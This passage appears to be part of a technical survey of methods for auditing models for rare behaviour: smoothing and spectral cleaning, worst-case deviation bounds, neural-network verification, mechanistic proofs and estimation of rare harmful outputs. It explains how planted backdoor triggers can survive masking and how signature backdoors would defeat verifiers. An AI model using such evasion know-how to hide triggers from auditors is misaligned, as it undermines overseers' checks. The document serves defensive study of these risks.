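Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measured the effect of smoothing on real networks. They studied explanations that select the most important features of an input, such as the patches of a photograph that lead a classifier to recognise a turtle. If an explanation is good, the classifier's answer should stay the same when more of the picture is shown. In one example, the classifier answered "loggerhead sea turtle" when shown the selected patches, but "coral reef" when shown three more.

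An explanation is hard stable at radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. Its soft stability is the fraction of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Sampling 738 random additions is enough to estimate this fraction to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling certificate for hard stability. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of additions would change it. This is much weaker than hard stability. Their images have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49. There are about 553 million ways to add up to five of the others, so about 28 million additions could still change the prediction without exceeding the 5% limit.

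The classifiers were smoothed by masking, which keeps each feature with probability λ and removes it otherwise. The tests used 2,000 photographs, 10,653 short texts from Twitter and four networks, with smaller samples for some comparisons. Mild smoothing, with λ at least 0.5, generally made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. Transformers lost accuracy more gradually than the older image networks, probably because their training already involves random masking.

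An older method by some of the same researchers gives hard guarantees for the smoothed classifier, but only up to a radius of 1/(2λ), which is just two features when λ = 0.25. That much smoothing also reduces accuracy considerably.

Masking can only switch features off, so its effect depends on the trigger. If the trigger is the presence of 20 features, masking multiplies its detector by λ²⁰, which is 0.12 at λ = 0.9. If the trigger is the absence of 20 features, every masked copy of a trigger input still contains it, so no amount of masking removes the reversal. Masking can even spread the reversal to other inputs. For example, if an input has only one of those 20 features on, half of its masked copies contain the trigger when λ = 0.5. The experiments by Jin and colleagues did not include planted triggers, so they provide little evidence about security.

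### The exceptions that people want

The Fourier method and smoothing both remove rare behaviour regardless of what it does, including exceptions that protect people. For the door that opens whenever 20 sensor bits show the fire pattern, the Fourier method returns the plain majority, even if every clean label is correct and some of the clean examples show a fire. This result still meets the theorem's criterion for success, because the mean squared error is tiny.

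Smoothing at ρ = 0.9 has the same result. When there is a fire, the smoothed output is −0.27 if all three readers vote to keep the door locked and −0.16 if only two do. The door stays locked in both cases.

The designer can protect the exception by giving it an input of its own. Let F be 1 when the sensors detect a fire and −1 otherwise. The rule for the door becomes

½ + ½F + ½Maj₃ − ½F · Maj₃,

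which has ten terms, none with a coefficient smaller than ¼. The Fourier method now keeps the exception, provided that half of the clean examples involve a fire, as uniform inputs require. Smoothing keeps it too, since F flips only 5% of the time.

| Behaviour | Share of inputs it changes | After smoothing at ρ = 0.9 | After the Fourier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-bit trigger | 0.0001% | removed | removed |
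| 13-bit trigger | 0.012% | remains | removed |
| 20-bit trigger, up to three bits wrong | 0.13% | partly remains | removed |
| Fire exception, 20 sensor bits | 0.00005% | removed | removed |
| Fire exception, one fire input | 25% | remains | remains |

The fire exception survives in the last row because the designer knew about it in advance. Someone still has to build a detector that recognises the 20-bit pattern and sets F. If the auditor cleans that detector by either method, it stops detecting fires.

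## Proving a bound on the largest deviation

Cleaning a model removes its rare behaviour, good or bad, before anyone has examined that behaviour. An auditor who wants to examine it first can search for the input at which the model deviates most from a trusted rule, then prove that no other input produces a larger deviation. The result does not depend on how often that input occurs.

### The largest gap over a stated set

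Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation of a model f from a reference model f₀ as

max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all inputs x in a set C,

where D measures how far apart two outputs are. They chose the worst case because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody expected. For the trigger rule, with the plain majority as reference and D as the absolute difference, the maximum deviation is 2. It would still be 2 if the pattern had 200 bits instead of 20, and no change in how often the inputs in C occur can affect it.

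The reference model represents expected behaviour. It could be a formula that practitioners have used for decades, such as a credit score, or a simple model that experts have checked. It could also be the previous version of a product, in which case the maximum deviation serves as a check on the update. Wei and colleagues warn that a developer could choose a reference that hides the new model's faults.

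They call C the certification set. It should contain every input the model might receive, including unlikely ones, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. When there are many features, they suggest taking every point within some distance r of a real example. Simple sets like this can include impossible inputs, such as a person recorded as both male and a wife in census data, which may make the maximum larger than necessary. The problem would be worse for the features of a language model, because an auditor doesn't know which on/off patterns a prompt can produce.

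A large deviation can be correct behaviour, as with the door that opens in a fire, which deviates from the majority vote by 2. Wei and colleagues therefore care as much about which input gives the largest deviation as about its size, and they leave it to an expert to judge whether the deviation is a fault.

### Trees, additive models and ensembles

The largest deviation is easy to compute when both models are decision trees. Each tree's output is constant within a leaf, so it is enough to compare the outputs for every pair of leaves that overlap in C. The tree for the trigger rule has 126 leaves and a tree for the majority has six, so this takes at most 756 comparisons.

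An additive model scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, sometimes converting the total into a probability. Suppose the reference is a tree. The reference is constant within each leaf, so the largest deviation there occurs where the additive model's total is highest or lowest. If C lets every feature vary independently, we can find the highest total by choosing the value that scores highest for each feature, and the lowest total in the same way. A tree with eight leaves requires only 16 of these calculations, and the work grows in proportion to the number of features.

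Ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, are harder. An input falls into one leaf of each tree, so finding the worst case means choosing one leaf per tree so that all the leaves overlap, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. Wei and colleagues choose leaves one tree at a time. At each step, they consider the leaves in each remaining tree that overlap those already chosen, and take the one that adds most to the deviation. These leaves need not overlap each other, so the total is an upper limit. If it is no higher than a deviation they have already found, they abandon that branch. If the search stops early, it still gives valid lower and upper bounds.

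These bounds can be loose. On a consumer loan dataset, the upper bound for a random forest (a common type of ensemble) stayed around 0.7, and the largest possible gap between two predicted probabilities is 1.

#### A mortgage example

Wei and colleagues tested the method on US mortgage applications from 2018. Lenders had approved about 93% of them. The reference model was a decision tree with eight leaves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on approvals and on denials, was 70.9%. The new model was additive and had a balanced accuracy of around 72%.

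The new additive model's prediction exceeded the reference tree's by the most for applicants who had asked for preapproval but whose debt payments were more than 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, while the additive model gave a lot of weight to the preapproval request. An expert might well agree with the tree's prediction.

The largest gaps in the other direction, where the tree's estimate is higher, were all in one leaf, which gives every applicant a 65.2% chance. Among the real test applications, the worst case was an applicant with an income of $77,000 seeking to borrow 95% of the price of a $415,000 home. When each numerical feature could move by a tenth of a standard deviation, the worst case became an applicant with an income of at most $28,500 and a loan slightly larger than the value of a $120,000 home. Here the additive model's lower estimate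 looks more sensible.

For additive models, the maximum was larger when C extended beyond the test applications, so testing only on real examples would have understated it. In a similar study of census data, the search found the maximum among people who reported capital losses of $1,598 to $1,759, where the additive model's scores dip for no obvious reason.

### Explanations fitted after training

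Many explanation methods fit a simple surrogate s to a finished model. Wei and colleagues repeat a common objection to relying on them, which is that an unusual input may look harmless according to the explanation and still cause havoc in the model. They express the gap as an inequality:

max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, s) + max D(s, f₀).

The last term is manageable if s is simple enough. The middle term requires a limit on the surrogate's error at every input. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that provided one and pointed out that finding one may be as hard as the original problem.

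The low-degree part of f is a surrogate of this kind, and its error is the high-degree tail h. The inequality then has a simple version for the output itself:

max f ≤ max s + max h.

An auditor therefore has to bound both the surrogate's worst output and the largest value of the tail. For the trigger rule, the low-degree part never differs from the majority by more than 0.0006, but the tail reaches 1.9998. The deviation is therefore at most 2.0004, a bound that is almost exact. Checking only the surrogate would miss nearly all of this deviation. The sum of the absolute values of the tail's coefficients would also bound the tail, but an auditor cannot establish that sum from random samples.

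### A complete list of pairs can hide the worst input

Suppose the tail is zero, so the surrogate equals the model. If it has degree 1, we can find the worst input by giving each feature the sign of its coefficient. At degree 2 this no longer works in general, because a feature may appear in many pairs, and the value that maximizes one pair's term may not maximize another's.

In fact, maximising a polynomial of degree 2 over all 2ⁿ inputs is NP-hard. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, in which we divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Let xᵢ be 1 if point i is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 equals 1 when points i and j are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the number of links between the groups is

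Σ (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2, summed over all linked pairs i and j.

This polynomial has degree 2. An algorithm that could quickly maximise every such polynomial would therefore solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard.

The difficulty already appears with three points that are all linked to each other. Each of the three terms is largest when its two points are in different groups, but there are only two groups, so two of the points must share one. The maximum of the sum is therefore 2, although the terms' separate maximums add up to 3. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and an auditor could in principle read every coefficient and still not know which combination of features is worst.

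The worst input can also be extremely rare. The square of x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ has degree 2, and each pair of features contributes at most 2. Its average is 100, but it reaches 10,000 at the two inputs where all 100 features are equal. Among a million random inputs, usually none gives a value above 2,500.

This example is easy to maximise because every coefficient is positive, and many other special cases are easy too. Useful upper bounds can also be available when the exact maximum is hard to find. For maximum cut, a well-known relaxation gives an upper bound at most about 14% above the true maximum. But the auditor still has to find or bound the maximum, even with a complete and exact list of interactions.

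### Verifying a neural network

Verification tools work directly from a network's weights. Most of the networks they handle use ReLU neurons, which output R(z) = max(z, 0). Five such neurons are enough for the trigger rule. If s is the sum of the three votes and m is the number of pattern bits that match, then

- g = R(s + 1) − R(s − 1) − 1 is the majority,
- A = R(m − 19) detects the pattern,
- f = g − 2R(g + A − 1) + 2R(A − g − 1) is the trigger rule.

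Bound propagation starts with a range for every input and computes a range for each neuron in turn. Here s lies between −3 and 3 and m between 0 and 20, so A lies between 0 and 1. The method treats the two neurons in g as if they could vary independently, so it gives g a range from −3 to 3. Carrying these ranges forward shows only that f − g lies between −6 and 6.

Branching tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases. For each of the eight settings of the votes, g is exactly 1 or −1, and the same calculation shows that the deviation is at most 2. Running the network on the pattern gives a deviation of 2, so this is the maximum over all 8.4 million inputs, and proving the upper bound took only eight cases. If we also split on whether neuron A is active, we can prove that f equals the majority whenever at least one pattern bit is wrong.

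Practical tools usually replace the simple ranges with tighter linear bounds, and often split the problem into cases according to whether individual neurons are active. The number of cases can double with each split, so even some small networks are very hard to verify. A signature backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe would defeat any practical verifier, because finding an input that triggers it would require forging a signature.

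#### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, using bound propagation combined with branching. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months mostly with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, came second with 3,108 problems decided.

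The problems combine large networks with small sets of inputs, or larger sets with small networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that one problem covers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One small photograph, with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 of its range |
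| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | A box around the variants of one sentence |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits, in two to six dimensions |

The sentence filters come closest to language-model safety, but the proofs cover only a small classifier, not the separate language model that turns each sentence into numbers. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible.

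The 94% success rate depends on the choice of problems, so it is weak evidence about arbitrary networks. In a separate test of six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

### Comparing a network with its explanation

When Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022, verification tools generally compared one network's output with a constant, within a small neighbourhood of one input. Bounding the maximum deviation requires comparing two models. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new file format can describe properties of several networks at once.

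Bounding each network separately gives a loose bound on their difference. If two identical networks each have outputs between 0 and 1, the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 1, although the true difference is always 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method that proves the difference is 0 by tracking it from layer to layer. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adds branching to such comparisons.

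*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses a similar technique to bound the largest deviation between a network and a version of it with polynomials in place of the activation functions. An auditor with a polynomial surrogate needs a similar bound. But the method works best when the two networks have the same structure and similar weights, which isn't the case for a surrogate fitted to a model's outputs.

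*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to candidate circuits, small parts of a model that are supposed to account for its behaviour. It proves that a circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance δ of the model's throughout a neighbourhood of an input. This gives the uniform bound that Wei and colleagues found missing, but only near chosen inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends claims about a transformer's attention from one input to a bounded set around it.

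Some proofs cover all possible text up to a given length. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that, after a particular fixed string, a model's output does not depend on any text that follows, up to a stated length. If the proof succeeds, no trigger in the added text can affect the output. They tested the algorithm on a single-layer transformer.

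### Compact proofs from mechanistic explanations

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

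Gross and colleagues studied the model's weights and found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. They also proved that a model of this design is right on a sequence if it is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers. Checking these simpler sequences takes far less computation than running the model on every input.

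| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The refinement in the last row deals with two quantities that depend on the same number. Finding the worst case of each separately lets that number take two different values at once, which is impossible. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving most of the shared dependence into one of the two quantities.

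These bounds are on average accuracy, not on the largest deviation. Each proof guarantees the right answer on every input it counts as correct, which a random sample cannot do. But the 95.3% proof leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee. Their share of all inputs is almost 50,000 times the share that contains the 20-bit trigger, so they could easily include a rare reversal.

The bounds weaken because the explanation describes each part of the model with small errors. The matrix that determines attention, for example, consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. It is a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each with its own main pattern. They couldn't explain how the leftover errors combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real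 error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They showed that its 512 ReLU neurons approximate an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. They then bounded the approximation error for all inputs at once, without running the model on each. As a fraction of the integral's average size, the bounds range from 0.48 to 0.70 and the actual errors from 0.03 to 0.05. Much of the gap arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

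*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used a more detailed explanation to obtain a tighter bound from a proof of the same length in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to construct one automatically for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one list of features. The proof bounds the error in each layer by multiplying the previous layer's error by the most that the layer can amplify it, then adding any new error. Part of the new error comes from ignoring interactions between features.

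The resulting bound is informative within a single layer of neurons but useless for the whole model. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to 60% and still reconstructed the model's activations almost as accurately, but the errors were too large for a useful proof.

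Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network. They suggest that future work might drop the worst-case assumption and estimate how the errors typically combine.

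## Estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to sample

Even when nobody can prove that a model never misbehaves, it may be possible to estimate how often it does. Wu and Hilton call this task low probability estimation. The auditor has a model, a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, and tries to estimate the probability that an output has the property, even when random sampling would almost never produce an example. The estimate applies only to that distribution, so it can be badly wrong if the inputs shift.

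### Why guessing zero looks accurate

Suppose a model misbehaves on one random input in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. Guessing zero without looking at the model gives a squared error of p², or 10⁻¹². Testing N random inputs and reporting the share that failed gives an expected squared error of about p/N. With 10,000 tests that is 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times larger than the error from guessing zero. Sampling does better only when N is above 1/p, here a million tests.

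As a warning, though, zero is useless, because it would also be the answer for a model that never fails.

Wu and Hilton therefore judge an estimate q by its ratio to the true probability. Their loss, adapted from 1968 research on telephony by Itakura and Saito, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q = p. However small p is, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so people who are unsure of p minimise their expected loss by reporting their expected value of p.

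### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating the probability that a model ranks a particular target token first among the 48,262 it could output next. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. Each input was a string of random tokens (words or fragments of words), drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or Python code.

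To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use roughly 65,536 model runs. On average, that many random inputs would contain less than one example of even the most common target.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution under which the event is more common, and weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is twice as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts half as much.

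For the 20-bit trigger, an auditor could sample from the shifted distribution described earlier, in which each pattern bit is correct with probability 0.9. Weighting each appearance of the pattern by 1/127,000 then makes the estimate correct on average. About 720 inputs are typically enough to get within 10% of the true probability, compared with 105 million under uniform sampling. But the auditor has to know the pattern to choose that distribution.

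Wu and Hilton used two methods to find a good distribution automatically. The first uses gradients to measure how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more likely. It draws every token independently, so it can miss combinations, such as when the target scores highest only if the last two tokens are equal. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can capture such combinations.

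Both searches need some sign that an input is getting closer to the event, and the five-neuron network for the trigger rule gives none. Its pattern-detecting neuron is inactive until all 20 bits match, so gradients on other inputs contain no information about the pattern.

#### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on random inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. This does not require an example of the event. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

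A more ambitious version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation vector into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, turning 65,536 recorded vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these synthetic vectors that produce the target token.

A similar method works for the trigger. Each half of the 20-bit pattern matches one input in 1,024, so 10,000 random inputs contain about ten matches for each half. Combining every first half with every second half gives 100 million combinations, about 95 of which match the whole pattern. This rate is correct because the halves are independent. If real inputs never matched both halves at once, the estimate would be the same but the true probability would be zero.

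#### Results

The table shows the average loss for each method. "Best constant" gives the same answer for every target and does about as well as ordinary sampling could.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
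| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version did best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Even so, that version's average loss of 1.48 is slightly worse than the loss from an estimate ten times too high. Quadratic Logit Decomposition's loss fell with more samples but levelled off above the importance-sampling losses, which suggests that its independence assumption was the main problem.

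These events were easy to define, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous single token. The behaviour that worries people usually involves long outputs or a series of actions.

### Scoring estimates of zero

The importance-sampling methods often found no example and returned zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor doesn't have.

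Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

∫ (t − p) · (t + s)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q.

The small positive number s keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low are penalised about equally, and larger values penalise underestimates more. With s = 0, setting α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss and α = 0 gives half the squared error. When averaging over targets, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α−2), so that the same relative error counts about equally for rare and less rare events.

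They also introduce an estimator based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It works on activation vectors and scores each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival:

1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors from random inputs.
2. Keep the 40% with the highest scores, and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
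3. Move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes its score below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until the target token wins, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

At 40% per round, about 23 rounds reach a probability of one in a billion.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the loss penalised underestimates. With α = 1.5, splitting had a lower average loss than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer model (17 against 67) and the four-layer model (28 against 47), and the two roughly tied on the two-layer model. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had the lower loss on all three models, including 8 against 670 on the one-layer model, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who mainly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition, even though it is usually less accurate.

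Importance sampling did best in the original experiments but now came last. Its estimates of zero counted in full without the fitted curve, and Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug that had weakened Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

The rarest targets are hard to use as a test because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer had a consistent lead at α = 1.5. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

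Splitting relies on an assumption about how common extreme activations are. In a test with 12 targets and hexadecimal inputs, assuming a normal distribution made 11 of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. The default assumption, under which extreme values are more common, did this for only one. An ordinary sample contains few extreme activations, so it provides little evidence about which assumption is right. The method may also count activation vectors that no real input can produce.

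### Rare responses to a single prompt

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

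To estimate such rates from fewer responses, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They added a fixed vector to the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled responses from this altered model, and weighted each harmful response by how much more or less probable it was under the original model. This gave estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

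Another 2026 method, logit path extrapolation, does better still on Qwen 3 4B. It mixes the original model's scores for each next token, in varying proportions, with those of a second version that has lost its tendency to refuse. As the original model's share rises, the mixture complies with harmful requests less often. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. The method measures the rate for mixtures that still comply often and extends the line to the original model.

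The test used harmful prompts that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of them the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many responses, and it beat importance sampling. The test scored only how well each method ranked the prompts, so it does not show that the estimated probabilities were accurate.

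The straight line has been observed but has no theory behind it, and it could mislead if the two versions misbehave in different ways. Suppose the original model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the altered version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". The line would track the rate of "numbskull" and predict one insult per million responses, when the true rate is 11 per million.

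Like the masking experiments, both methods start from a given prompt, so they cannot find an unknown trigger.

### The matching sampling principle

The probability of an event can be easy to calculate even when nobody can find an example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to turn its input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the risk of catastrophic behaviour in this way, from a network's structure.

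*ARC progress update* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about a million. This method relies on independence. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and if they exclude each other, it is zero.

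The Center's research now centres on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For each type of network, there should be an estimation algorithm that takes the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, with the explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves. For every number N, the algorithm should:

- take no longer than running the network on N random inputs;
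- have an expected squared error no larger than that of N random samples;
- deduce its answer from the network's structure.

The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. Eric admits that the Center has no formal definition of the last requirement, but an example shows what it means. Suppose an algorithm estimates from a network's structure that it outputs 1 on half of all 20-bit inputs, then finds that 100 particular inputs all give 1. Treating those 100 inputs as a sample would give an estimate of 1. A deductive algorithm changes its answer only for those inputs, so its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. To raise it further, the algorithm would need an explanation of why the other inputs also give 1.

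As stated, the principle allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. To rule this out, the Center gives the network a second input, drawn at random after the explanation is fixed, and requires the algorithm to do well on average over this second input.

Even if the principle is true, it does not guarantee a warning about rare events. For an event of probability p, guessing zero matches sampling in squared error until the number of samples N reaches about 1/p. Eric expects algorithms that match sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because these have a lot of structure to exploit. This hope motivates the programme, but it is a stronger claim than the principle.

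### Multiplying in one condition at a time

The Center first tested the idea on half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here one that passes through the origin. Given several random half-spaces, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all of them. This is also the probability that several neurons with random weights are all active at once. The algorithm works as follows:

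1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply it by the function that is 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside.
3. Replace the result with its best mean-square approximation of low degree.
4. Repeat for the remaining half-spaces, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

The third step discards the high-degree tail, as truncation did for the trigger rule. This does less harm here because a probability is an average, so the polynomial does not have to be right at any particular input. For example, the detector for the 20-bit pattern is a product of 20 factors (1 + aᵢyᵢ)/2. If we multiply them in one at a time and keep only the constant term, we get ½, then ¼, and finally 2⁻²⁰, which is the pattern's exact probability, although the same truncation is useless for predicting what happens when the pattern appears.

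Higher-degree terms matter when conditions depend on each other. Suppose the same condition, y₁ = 1, appears twice. Keeping only constants gives ¼, but keeping degree 1 gives

(1 + y₁)/2 · (1 + y₁)/2 = (1 + y₁)/2,

whose average is the correct ½. Now suppose one condition is y₁y₂ = 1 and the next is y₁y₂ = −1. They can never both hold, but an algorithm that keeps only degree 1 discards the product y₁y₂ and again estimates ¼.

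Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains why such failures are uncommon for random conditions. The discarded terms affect the answer only if they correlate with the product of the remaining conditions. When those conditions are random and sufficiently symmetric, one can calculate in advance which terms are likely to matter and keep them. The same approach roughly matches sampling at counting the solutions of random logical formulas. The Center does not yet have a solution for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

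### Results for random networks

Cumulant propagation extends this approach to the layers of a network. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm starts with a normal distribution over inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order, without running the network on any input.

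The 20-bit pattern shows why the order matters for rare events. The number of matching bits has mean 10 and variance 5. A normal distribution with these values puts the probability of a full match at about 11 in a million, roughly 11 times too high. Correcting for the fourth cumulant overshoots and gives a slightly negative probability. Adding the sixth-order correction gives 1.25 in a million, which is 31% too high. (The odd cumulants above the first are zero.)

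Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested cumulant propagation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, or networks of fully connected layers) had random weights and four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each. The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases reaching the same mean squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations.

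Wu and colleagues also prove that the saving grows in proportion to the width n when the number of layers is fixed, the activation functions are polynomial, and the required squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller. The algorithm performs less well as the number of layers grows.

The algorithm's advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%, using about as many operations as N samples would take. If N is one million, that is a probability of one in 100 million, and sampling would probably find no examples. The algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling does for the same accuracy, but its unoptimised code often takes longer to run.

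Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer could train a network to reduce it. Training on samples cannot correct a failure too rare to appear in them, but an estimate of its probability might reveal it. Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another in this way, though the method did no better than ordinary training.

#### From random to trained networks

These results cover untrained networks. The Center acknowledges that in a trained network, particular high-order departures from a normal distribution can become much more important. There are far too many to track them all, but ignoring them can make an estimate badly wrong. In the earlier three-part distribution, any three bits behave like fair coin flips, but the trigger appears in one input in 40. An estimator that used only statistics up to third order would give the same answer for this distribution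 as for fair coin flips, so one of the two answers would be badly wrong.

As a remedy, the Center proposes giving the algorithm "advice" that says which high-order terms to track. A separate procedure would update the advice at each step of training, as the network acquires its structure. The Center compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and this procedure to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. It has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer when only the output weights are trained.

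Analysing a network one layer at a time can also lose information. The Center describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two results agree. The output is always 1, but an algorithm that can't analyse the function treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as ½. To avoid this error, the algorithm must detect that both layers perform the same calculation.

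### The hidden input

Estimating such probabilities accurately is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is likely to work for every network. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a function that outputs either 0 on all N inputs or 1 on exactly one hidden input. The two cases are equally likely, and no feasible computation can distinguish them. The probability of a 1 is therefore either 0 or 1/N, and the Center considers their average, 1/(2N), a reasonable estimate.

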